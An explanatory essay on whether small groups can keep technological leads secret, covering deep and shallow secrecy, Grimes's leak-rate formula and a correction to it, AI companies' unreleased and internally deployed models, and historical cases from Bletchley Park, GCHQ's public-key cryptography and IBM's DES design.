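# Hidden technological leads: whether small groups can keep advanced capabilities secret, and what this means for the public and for AI

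## What a hidden technological lead is and how it can be studied

A hidden technological lead is a working capability that one group has and others lack, and whose existence or level the group conceals from the public. The group may be a state agency, a company, a family, a guild or a religious order. Can such a group hold technology well ahead of what the public knows about, and how would that affect the public?

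The definition excludes theories that nobody has turned into a working device. It also excludes open advantages, such as that of a chipmaker whose rivals can buy and measure its product, and secrets that involve no capability, such as what ministers said at a meeting.

Artificial intelligence (AI) made the question topical in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that two leading AI companies have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her this, but outsiders cannot check how large the difference is. The sources also described a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that neither company had announced such a policy, and OpenAI had released new models a week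 earlier.

### What a holder can conceal

The holder of a capability can conceal that it exists, how strong it is, how it works, and what they use it for. In practice, some of these can be secret while others are known.

During the Second World War the United States hid the existence of its atomic bomb programme, whereas a company that announces an AI model but withholds its measurements hides only how strong the model is. OpenAI disclosed some of its measurements in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gave internal figures on how well the company's models predict text. AI companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

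How a technology works can stay secret even when everyone can see the results. A glassmaker who sells unusually clear glass shows buyers what he can make without telling them the recipe. AI companies do much the same when they sell access to a model over the internet but keep the model itself on their own machines.

Use is the easiest of the four to overlook. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities and usage as separate items for AI companies to disclose. A company may sell a model to the public while also using it to work on the code that trains its successor. A customer can know exactly how good the model is without knowing about this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public has a stake in such hidden use even if every released product is safe, because internal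 use is "upstream" of release, in that a company using its best systems to speed up its research is deciding which products will exist later, and when.

### Lead time and concealment time

Lead time is how long the holder has the capability before anyone else develops it independently. Concealment time is how long the public does not know that the holder has it. The two can differ by decades, though people often treat them as one number.

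In an invented example, a navy builds a machine in 1950 that detects submarines at ten times the usual distance. In 1956 a university laboratory independently builds the same machine and publishes the design. The navy keeps its machine secret until 1980, when it opens its files. Its lead time is six years and its concealment time is thirty. For the last twenty-four of those years, the navy no longer has a lead, but the public wrongly believes that the university built the machine first.

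If the navy instead showed the machine to reporters in 1952 without explaining how it works, the concealment time would drop to two years. The lead time would stay at six years, or perhaps shrink a little, because the laboratory would now know that such a machine is possible. A rival fleet cares mostly about the lead time, while a voter who wants to hold the navy to account cares about the concealment time.

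In 1956 the laboratory rediscovered the machine, meaning that it independently found what the navy had kept secret. If a spy had stolen the plans in 1953, the navy would have lost its practical advantage over the spy's employer three years before that rediscovery. Lead time, as defined here, is therefore an upper limit on how long the holder was the only one with the capability.

### Deep and shallow secrets

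What the public can do about a hidden lead depends on whether it knows that something is being kept secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen (2010) reworked it for governments in *Deep Secrecy*. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what the boss said there, faces a shallow secret. If she does not know the meeting took place, the secret is deep.

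Pozen calls a government secret deep if a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence how the group uses it. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can form some estimate of what it is. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

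The sorts of people who know a secret matter because, if intelligence officers share it with even a few Justice Department lawyers, the lawyers have other duties and may object. Timing matters because disclosure can come too late to be of use. Pozen would still count an assassination plot as a deep secret if the public learned of it just after the killing, since no outsider had the chance to stop it.

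Whether a secret is deep or shallow can depend on how it is described, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Americans in wartime assumed that their government was developing new weapons, so the atomic bomb was a shallow secret if described as "a weapons programme". It was a deep one if described as "a weapons programme based on nuclear technology", at least if hardly anyone outside could have anticipated it. Pozen has no general rule for picking the right description, beyond asking whether what people knew gave them fair notice of what they didn't. The same problem arises with AI companies. Newspapers write about companies having something better than their public products, so that is a shallow secret at most, but it may be a deep secret that a particular unreleased model has acquired a particular new ability.

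Citizens can contest shallow secrets by questioning officials, going to court, or filing a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that gives people access to federal records. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that requesters find it hard to ask for records whose existence they do not suspect. When a secret is deep, citizens can rely only on the good faith of the people keeping it.

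Shallow secrets can still be harmful. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, drew attention to those that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. Pozen's argument applies only partly to companies, because it rests in part on the fact that a government acts in its citizens' name and spends their taxes. Private firms do neither, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them. But the argument's practical point, that nobody can challenge something they have never thought of, applies to companies too.

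### The selection problem

Historians can study only the secrets that came out, which makes it hard to estimate how long hidden leads last. Building on an argument by the philosopher David Coady, Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can work out what share of all secrets comes to light, because nobody can list the ones still being kept. Hagen uses this point against claims that conspiracies are soon exposed. Pozen concedes much the same about deep state secrets, which researchers can study only after they emerge and can never compare with the ones still unknown.

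A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a hundred secret projects begin in 1980. Fifty become public after five years, and the other fifty stay hidden for a hundred. A historian in 2020 would find only the first fifty and calculate an average concealment time of five years. The true average is 52.5 years, but the historian could not work that out from the fifty available files, however carefully they studied them. The distortion is worse for recent decades. Of the secrets that began in 2010, the historian could find only those that lasted ten years or less.

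The real world may contain no such hidden half. Known cases are also biased in the other direction, toward secrets that lasted, because a secret that came out within three weeks rarely gets a book written about it. Known cases may therefore understate how long secrets last, but their durations are not a strict minimum.

Exposure is also a poor test of whether secrecy worked. Hagen takes up Coady's second point, that many schemes need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. For example, keeping a weapon secret until its first use in battle provides most of the benefit of secrecy.

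Popular claims tend to overstate the number of hidden leads. It is easy to claim that a government is hiding a miraculous engine, and a believer can treat the lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. Several incompatible stories often circulate about the same event, and at most one of them can be true. Even Hagen, who wants people to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, grants that many supposed confessions are clearly dubious.

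Still, people sometimes correctly suspect a secret before they can prove it. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* gives the example of American political activists in the 1960s who suspected the government of infiltrating their movements. The public learned that they were right after a group of citizens stole files from an office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and shared them with the press. That secret concerned police methods rather than technology, but it is a reason not to assume a claim is false merely because it began as a rumour.

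### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of secrecy start from the number of people who know a secret and the leak rate, which is the chance per year that each of them reveals it, deliberately or accidentally. The models can show what would have to be true for a large group to stay silent for decades, but the leak rate has to be estimated from other evidence, usually secrets that leaked. Pozen also gives a reason to doubt that one rate fits all cases. Secrets normally leak more when more people know them, but an unhappy insider who knows a very deep secret has few colleagues to complain to and may go straight to the press. Pozen thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the *New York Times* about a Bush administration surveillance programme.

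Opened archives are the best source for dates. They can show when a device first worked and when outsiders first heard of it. Comparing them with the published record gives both the lead time and the concealment time for a single case. However, the records are old by the time outsiders can read them, and they include only what an institution kept and agreed to release.

A narrower method is to investigate particular claims, which shows how often an alleged hidden technology turns out to be real when someone competent checks. Such investigations are good at ruling out false claims, but they provide no evidence about deep secrets, because an investigation has to start from a suspicion.

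Researchers can use statistics and experiments to study people outside the secret. They compare inventors, firms or survey respondents who face more secrecy with similar ones who face less, and estimate the effect. This avoids part of the selection problem, because researchers can measure the effect of a known secrecy rule without knowing how many secrets exist. However, the results come mostly from shallow secrecy, the kind that researchers can observe.

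AI companies' own records are the most recent evidence and in some ways the most detailed. They include test results, safety reports and statements about when staff began using a model, but the companies write them and choose what to include. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only inside a company. Sometimes outsiders can check a result without seeing the tool that helped produce it. According to Exame, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from an unreleased version of the company's model Claude, and the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said that they had verified it. Such a check shows the model's minimum ability in mathematics,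 but not its other abilities or how safe it is.

### The AI terms

The AI models discussed here are large networks of simple calculating units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model an enormous number of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe two stages of this process. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs developers want. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch.

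Keeping an AI model secret requires concealing its training, which needs buildings full of hardware, and protecting the finished weights, which are numbers that a thief could copy.

Computing capacity, or "compute", means chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts compare data centres in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a site with 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 has 20,000 H100-equivalents. Training a model takes compute, and so does each use of it, so a company's researchers and customers share a limited supply.

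A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Pachocki proposes to track that frontier with log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a pre-trained model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. For a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, Hindustan Times reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for its successor GPT-4, and about 0.76 at the recent point when models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. Companies train on different data and split text into pieces differently, so a rival's score might not be comparable. The measure may also miss improvements from post-training.

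An unreleased model is one that exists inside a company but that the public cannot use. Internal deployment is the use of a model for work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Many writers reserve the term for systems available only to the developer, but Charnock and colleagues include models that are also on sale, because the narrower definition would exclude a released model used for sensitive work on its successor.

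The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, a delay that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites as a precedent for keeping developments internal. If testing counts as use, GPT-4's release gap was at least half a year. Some models are never released, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, so their gap has no end date. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment.

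A company can also release part of what it has developed and keep the rest secret. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". One of the researchers interviewed expected companies to sell the cheaper student and never release the teacher, partly because a rival with access to the teacher could distil it too.

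## Mathematical models of how long a secret lasts

People often doubt that a large group is hiding something because they think somebody would have talked. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, made this argument about the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some people believed that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known of the plot, failed to stop it and then hidden its failure. Keeley replied that a modern bureaucracy contains too many people with different aims to keep such a secret, and that at least one agent would have told a reporter, a lover or a relative.

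Keeley also argued that these theories become harder to believe as they get older. Each time an investigation finds nothing, the believer has to explain why, often by adding the investigators and then the press to the plot. Eventually the believer has to distrust almost every public institution.

This second argument applies poorly to hidden technology. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a small group that evades investigators has no need to recruit them, and that a deep secret has no investigators to begin with. The argument about talkative bureaucrats applies better, but Hagen objects that what an agent tells a lover may go no further. The bureaucrat argument also includes no numbers. Most of the interesting cases lie somewhere between four people keeping a secret for a week, which is obviously possible, and four million keeping one for a century, which probably isn't.

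### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to estimate how long a secret can last, in order to test popular claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model uses the number of people who know the secret (N), the number of years they have kept it (t), and the yearly leak rate per person (p). It assumes that people leak independently and that a single leak is enough to expose everything.

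One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N people stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks during the year is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and applies the Poisson distribution, a standard description of rare, independent events. If such events happen φ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in t years is exp(−tφ), where exp means "e, about 2.718, to the power of". The chance of exposure is what remains:

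L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

Because the leak rate can't be looked up, Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. Setting L to 0.5 makes tφ equal to 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), which leaves p as the only unknown.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
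| PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

PRISM collected internet communications for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. The contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Dividing 0.693 by six years gives a φ of about 0.116, so the 30,000 employees together had an 88.4% chance of keeping the secret through any one year. The remaining 11.6% chance of a leak works out to about four in a million per employee a year.

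In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and did not give them penicillin after it became an effective cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, made this public in 1972. In the FBI case, the bureau's chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about faulty forensic science before the public found out.

These rates are easier to compare in person-years, where one person-year is one person keeping the secret for one year. The PRISM rate is one damaging leak per 244,000 person-years and the FBI rate is one per 4,100, a sixtyfold difference. Grimes used the lowest of the three rates in his calculations to give the conspirators every advantage.

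### What the numbers imply

Suppose 5,000 employees of a company know about an unreleased product and must keep it secret for a year. If the company resembles Grimes's case with the low leak rate, φ is 0.0202 and the chance of exposure is about 2%. If it resembles his case with the high rate, φ is 0.706 and the chance is about 51%.

Grimes's best-known conclusion is that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. He calculated the group size at which the chance of exposure reaches 5%, which is 2,521 people for a secret kept for five years and fewer than 1,000 for one kept for much longer than ten. That threshold is sensible for a plotter who wants to be 95% sure of success, but it is the wrong one for the public to judge whether a secret could exist, because a group just over the limit still has almost a 95% chance of keeping its secret.

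With the same formula and leak rate, a group of about 36,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for five years, and a group of 1,000 would have an even chance of keeping it for about 170 years. So the low leak rate supports Grimes's conclusion about hundreds of thousands of conspirators but not his remark about a thousand.

### A flaw in the formula

Grimes's φ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but the second formula uses it as an average number of leaks per year, which has no upper limit. If a million people each had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, one would expect 10,000 leaks that year, but the formula allows for at most one. Under the formula, even an unlimited number of conspirators would have a 37% chance (exp(−1)) of surviving a year undetected, and the chance of exposure could never reach 95% in less than about three years.

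Grimes estimates that a Moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years, and a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 participants within 3.17 years. The additional 300,000 people shorten the time by only six months because both times are already close to the model's three-year minimum.

The fix is to leave out the Poisson step. If each of N people stays silent in each of t years with probability 1 − p, the secret survives with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), so

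L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

With this form, the chance of exposure reaches 95% after about 1.8 years for the Moon hoax and about 1.0 year for the cancer cure. For the company with 5,000 staff, the chance of exposure in a year stays at 2% at the low leak rate but rises from 51% to 71% at the high one. Recalculating the leak rates with the same form lowers them by at most 6%. The flaw therefore made very large conspiracies look safer than they are under Grimes's own assumptions, but it has little effect when N times p is small.

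Grimes published a correction five weeks later, but it dealt with a different mistake. The original paper had also modelled conspirators who die off over time. With 5,000 conspirators, the chance that the secret had been exposed rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared the fall to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with an integral that adds up the risk as the group shrinks. He didn't change the definition of φ, so the upper limit of 1 remained.

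The limit remains in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), but it has little effect there because Grimes counts in weeks, so the formula allows up to one leak a week. He estimated that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would have even odds of exposure after 11 weeks. The yearly version of his formula gives about 37 weeks for the same people and the same annual leak rate. The result should not depend on the unit of time, and the corrected formula gives about 10 weeks either way.

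### A secret that held

Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, is a test case that was not used in the estimates. About 10,000 people worked there, and the main secret stayed hidden from the public for 29 years after the war, which makes 290,000 person-years. At the low leak rate, both versions of the formula give a 69% chance of exposure in that time.

Bletchley Park's secret held, which is consistent with the low rate, since at that rate it had a 31% chance of holding. The result does rule out the high rate for organisations of its kind. At 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, the expected number of leaks over the period is about 71, and the chance of none is practically zero. Any rate above roughly ten in a million would have made exposure at least 95% likely.

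One case can't show much more than this. Bletchley Park is famous partly because its staff kept quiet for so long, so choosing it as a test biases the result towards secrecy, just as choosing PRISM biases it towards exposure. Many of the 10,000 staff also saw only a fragment of the work, so it is unclear which of them to count.

### Who counts as knowing the secret

Grimes counted whole institutions. His figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, and his figure for Tuskegee comes from the present-day officer corps of the Public Health Service. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that such a count includes everyone down to the janitor, when PRISM may have involved hundreds of people or even tens. Hagen quotes a related point from Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, that people can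 work on a secret project without knowing what it is for.

Grimes responds that counting too many people makes the estimated leak rate too low, which makes secrets look easier to keep. This holds if he also counts whole institutions when he applies the rate and a similar share of staff knows the secret each time, because the two errors then roughly cancel. He did count this way for the supposed Moon landing hoax, using NASA's peak employment, although Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to stage one.

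The published leak rate is misleading when applied only to the people who really know the secret. Suppose that 300 people knew about PRISM. Grimes's method, which assumes a 50% chance of exposure within six years, would then give a leak rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the published figure. Using the published rate with 300 people would give only a 0.7% chance of exposure in that time. Ross used Grimes's formula to calculate that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. He meant this as a limitation of the argument, which cannot rule out small plots, but it also suggests that a rate per employee does not describe a close circle of people who all know the secret.

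In his 2021 paper, Grimes defended his head counts differently. He argued that dividing a scientific conspiracy into compartments fails because researchers elsewhere check each other's claims, so they too would have to join the plot. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that thousands of published climate studies are fraudulent, but it does not help with hidden technology, where the holder publishes nothing for outsiders to check. Hagen gives the example of scientists at the drug company Merck who find a cure for cancer that their managers decide to suppress. He sees no reason why everyone at Merck would know, let alone the staff of seven rival companies, whom Grimes also counted.

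### What three exposed cases can show

Even if the head counts were exact, the selection problem would remain, because all three secrets came out. Hagen thinks this leaves the estimate without a basis. If nine other programmes of the same size as PRISM had stayed hidden for the same six years, the true leak rate would be about a tenth of the rate estimated from PRISM alone.

Grimes admits that the sample may bias his estimate upwards, but he expects his generous choices elsewhere to outweigh this. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate has the same problem as the other three, because people know about it only because it came out. A better defence is that his conclusion about large conspiracies has a wide margin for error. For a conspiracy of 400,000 people, exposure would still be likely within about five years even if the leak rate were ten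 times lower than he assumed. His conclusion has no such margin for groups of a few hundred or a few thousand, the size of many plausible secret projects.

Grimes describes his rates as lower bounds, but an estimate could be too high if the secret came out early through bad luck. If one programme with 30,000 people lasts six years, the standard 95% range for its leak rate runs from about 0.14 to 20 in a million, wide enough to fit almost any view of how well people keep secrets.

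Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee secret. Grimes started counting in 1947 because he regarded the study as ethical until penicillin was available. Hagen replies that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932, and that whether a secret was wrong to keep doesn't affect how long people kept it. Counting 40 years instead of 25 lowers the leak rate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, below the rate Grimes called the best case for conspirators. Hagen takes this as proof that several thousand people can keep a secret for four decades. But even at the PRISM rate, the formula gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so the case contradicts Grimes's summary more than his mathematics. Tuskegee is also a strange example of secrecy, because the doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout and concealed the truth mainly from their patients.

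### Leaks that nobody believes

Grimes assumes that one leak ends a secret, but Hagen shows that this was false in Grimes's own cases. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden did. Congress took an interest in Klein's story, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. At Tuskegee, a group that included the Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins sent an editorial to two national newspapers, but it had no effect.

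This objection weakens the estimates less than it seems to, because Grimes measured the time until the public accepted that something had happened, so his data already include the failed warnings. His p is the rate of successful leaks, and people must talk more often than that. This difference also answers Robbins's joke that a leak rate of a few in a million would leave the language without a word for gossip, since people gossip all the time but rarely produce proof that a newspaper will print.

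The chance that a leak is believed varies, which matters to anyone applying the rate to other secrets. People may dismiss an engineer who describes a secret aircraft to a reporter, but they can check a leaked file by running it. Even an unproven leak may turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because outsiders then have something to ask about.

The risk of exposure also varies with members' willingness to talk, and a single constant p averages over this variation. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. Dentith points out that this can change over time, since a new government might reward a confession that the old one would have punished. Robbins makes a similar point about secrets that matter less as the years pass, and adds that death does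 not always end the risk, because people leave papers in attics.

The model is most useful when t is the length of time the holder needs secrecy. As Coady argued, many schemes succeed before they are exposed. A company with a one-year head start cares about the 2% or 71% risk for that year, and exposure in year ten would do it little harm. Hagen warns against using such cases to predict how long other secrets last, because people who need permanent secrecy may plan for it from the start.

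### Adding rediscovery

Grimes left out discovery by outsiders in both papers, noting that it could only make exposure more likely. The outsiders would be investigators in the case of the false stories he had in mind. Hagen mentions that Soviet astronomers tracked the Moon landing and had a strong motive to reveal a fake. If the secret is a technology, outsiders could also build it themselves.

Both risks fit into one formula if each is a hazard, meaning the rate per year at which a lead that has survived so far comes to an end. For small leak rates the hazard from leaks is N times p. If r is the hazard from rediscovery and the two are independent, they add up:

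h = Np + r

The chance that the holder loses its lead within t years is then

1 − exp(−(Np + r)t)

Unlike φ, this hazard has no upper limit. The formula assumes that a leak reveals enough for outsiders to copy the technology. If a leak reveals only that the technology exists, the lead continues, though probably with a higher r, since rivals now know it can be built.

Suppose that 5,000 people share a technical secret and that outsiders have a rediscovery hazard of 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), or one rediscovery every five years on average. At the low leak rate, Np is 0.02, so the total hazard is 0.22 and the lead has even odds of lasting about 3.1 years. Without rediscovery, it would have even odds of lasting 34 years. Cutting the staff to 500 extends the 3.1 years only to 3.4, because the staff account for little of the risk. At the high leak rate, Np is 1.2 and the lead has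 even odds of lasting only about six months. A smaller team would help a great deal in that case, because leaks make up most of the hazard.

The two hazards are equal when N = r/p. If r is 0.2, that is about 49,000 people at the low leak rate and about 800 at the high one. Below that size, rivals' progress threatens the lead more than leaks by staff do.

In practice r is unlikely to stay constant. It may be close to zero while the necessary science is missing and rise steeply once the key ideas are published. In that case an integral has to replace the simple product, as in Grimes's correction. The hazards may also not be independent, because an employee who joins a competitor and hints at what works raises both.

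When another group rediscovers a capability, the original holder loses its lead, but the public may still not know the capability exists. How long it stays hidden from the public therefore depends mainly on Np, even when r determines how long the lead lasts. In the example with 5,000 people and the low leak rate, the lead would probably be gone in about three years, while the public might not learn of the capability for another thirty.

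## Secret leads in codes and codebreaking

Most scientists want to publish first, because their work gains value as other people learn of it. But work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it, as the British government mathematician James Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Professional cryptographers therefore work in closed communities, and their employers normally reveal old secrets only when they see no further benefit in keeping them. A few of those secrets have come out with dates, so we can compare how long each lead lasted with how long it was concealed.

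### Ultra and Colossus

Ultra was the Allied name for the intelligence that Bletchley Park produced by reading enemy messages during the Second World War. Much of it came from messages enciphered on Enigma, a portable machine that the German forces used widely. The German high command protected its most important teleprinter messages with the Lorenz machine. To help break the Lorenz cipher, Tommy Flowers and other Post Office engineers built Colossus, an electronic machine that compared intercepted text with the patterns of the Lorenz's wheels at about 5,000 characters a second. The first Colossus started work at Bletchley in early 1944.

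Colossus could do only a narrow range of tasks, but it was among the first large electronic computing machines. For decades the public thought the first was ENIAC, which the US Army showed to reporters in February 1946. If the two machines count as the same capability, Colossus had a lead of about two years.

The secret lasted much longer. Frederick Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, and the British government released photographs of Colossus a year later. By then, historians had been writing about the war for three decades without knowing that Allied commanders had been reading German messages, and Flowers had been unable to tell anyone what he had built.

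John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded messages to Soviet intelligence. As a result, Moscow knew more about Bletchley than the British public did for thirty years.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the setting that scrambles and unscrambles the text. The armed forces had trouble supplying these keys. Ellis worked on such problems at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, in the group that protected government communications. He had assumed a shared key was unavoidable, because a recipient with no secret knowledge would be in the same position as an eavesdropper.

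Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. Because the recipient took part in the scrambling, the two callers would not need to share anything in advance. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he proved it was possible in principle.

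Ellis's proof used three enormous lookup tables, and an eavesdropper could have copies of all of them. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks it up in the first table to get another number x, and sends x to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table to get the coded text. The recipient then looks up the coded text and k in the third table to recover the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k. In today's terms, x is the public key and k is the private key. Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970, but he had no practical way to make the tables.

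Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. For example, the recipient could choose the primes 5 and 7 and send their product, 35. To send the number 3, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 12. The recipient uses the primes to work out which powers of 12 he needs. He divides the 5th power by 7 and the 3rd power by 5. Both divisions leave a remainder of 3, and the only number below 35 that fits both is 3. An eavesdropper sees only 35 and 12. Anyone can find the prime factors of 35, but no ordinary computer can find them for a product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

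Two months later, Malcolm Williamson proposed another method. He then proposed a simpler one, in which two people exchange numbers openly and both arrive at the same secret key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the general idea in 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA method, which Ellis regarded as essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead was a little over six years for the idea and about three years and four months for the first workable version. The lead for Williamson's simpler method is less certain. His internal paper is dated August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same method, but Ellis wrote, without giving a date, that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

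Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ did not acknowledge until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ released Ellis's account on 1 December 1997, a few days after he died, according to Schneier (1998) in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. It was the first of six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, that GCHQ put online. Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ellis's original proof took even longer to appear. GCHQ's director published it to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, posted the links in March 2016, 46 years after Ellis wrote the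 proof.

Secrecy delayed the public's use of the technique by at most six years, since after 1977 anyone could read how to do it. The two further decades of silence mainly deprived the inventors of credit. Ellis had described Williamson's method inside GCHQ so often that people credited Ellis with it, so people besides the three inventors clearly knew the secret, though there is no count of them.

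### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the cipher's designers, finally gave the reasons for its design. By 1974, Coppersmith wrote, the team knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design reasons private because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage over other countries.

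DES scrambles a block of 64 bits (ones and zeros) in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes some of the key into the text and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Someone who knows a message and its coded form but not the key soon can't work out the bits in between, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following the difference between two messages. The mixing step uses an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are the two pieces of text and k is the piece of key, then

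(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows how the two texts differ also knows how the two S-box inputs differ, even without knowing either input.

The S-box then turns the input difference into an output difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. For a given input difference there are 32 pairs of inputs and 16 output differences, so an even spread would give two pairs to each. But in the first S-box, the input difference 110100 produces one particular output difference for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker assumes that a likely step like this one happens in each round. If two coded messages have the predicted final difference, the assumptions were probably all correct, and the attacker can start to deduce bits of the key.

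IBM's designers could not remove these patterns, but they made them less reliable for an attacker. They required that no output difference occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box affected by the difference cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes. The most promising pattern left to an attacker affects three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and the designers arranged the tables so that its chance of surviving each such round is about 1 in 234.

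In the best version of the attack, the pattern has to hold for twelve rounds, which means surviving six times. The chance of that is about one in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which matches the number of messages Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated they would need. The attacker would have to get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt all of these messages, which total more than a million gigabytes of text. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

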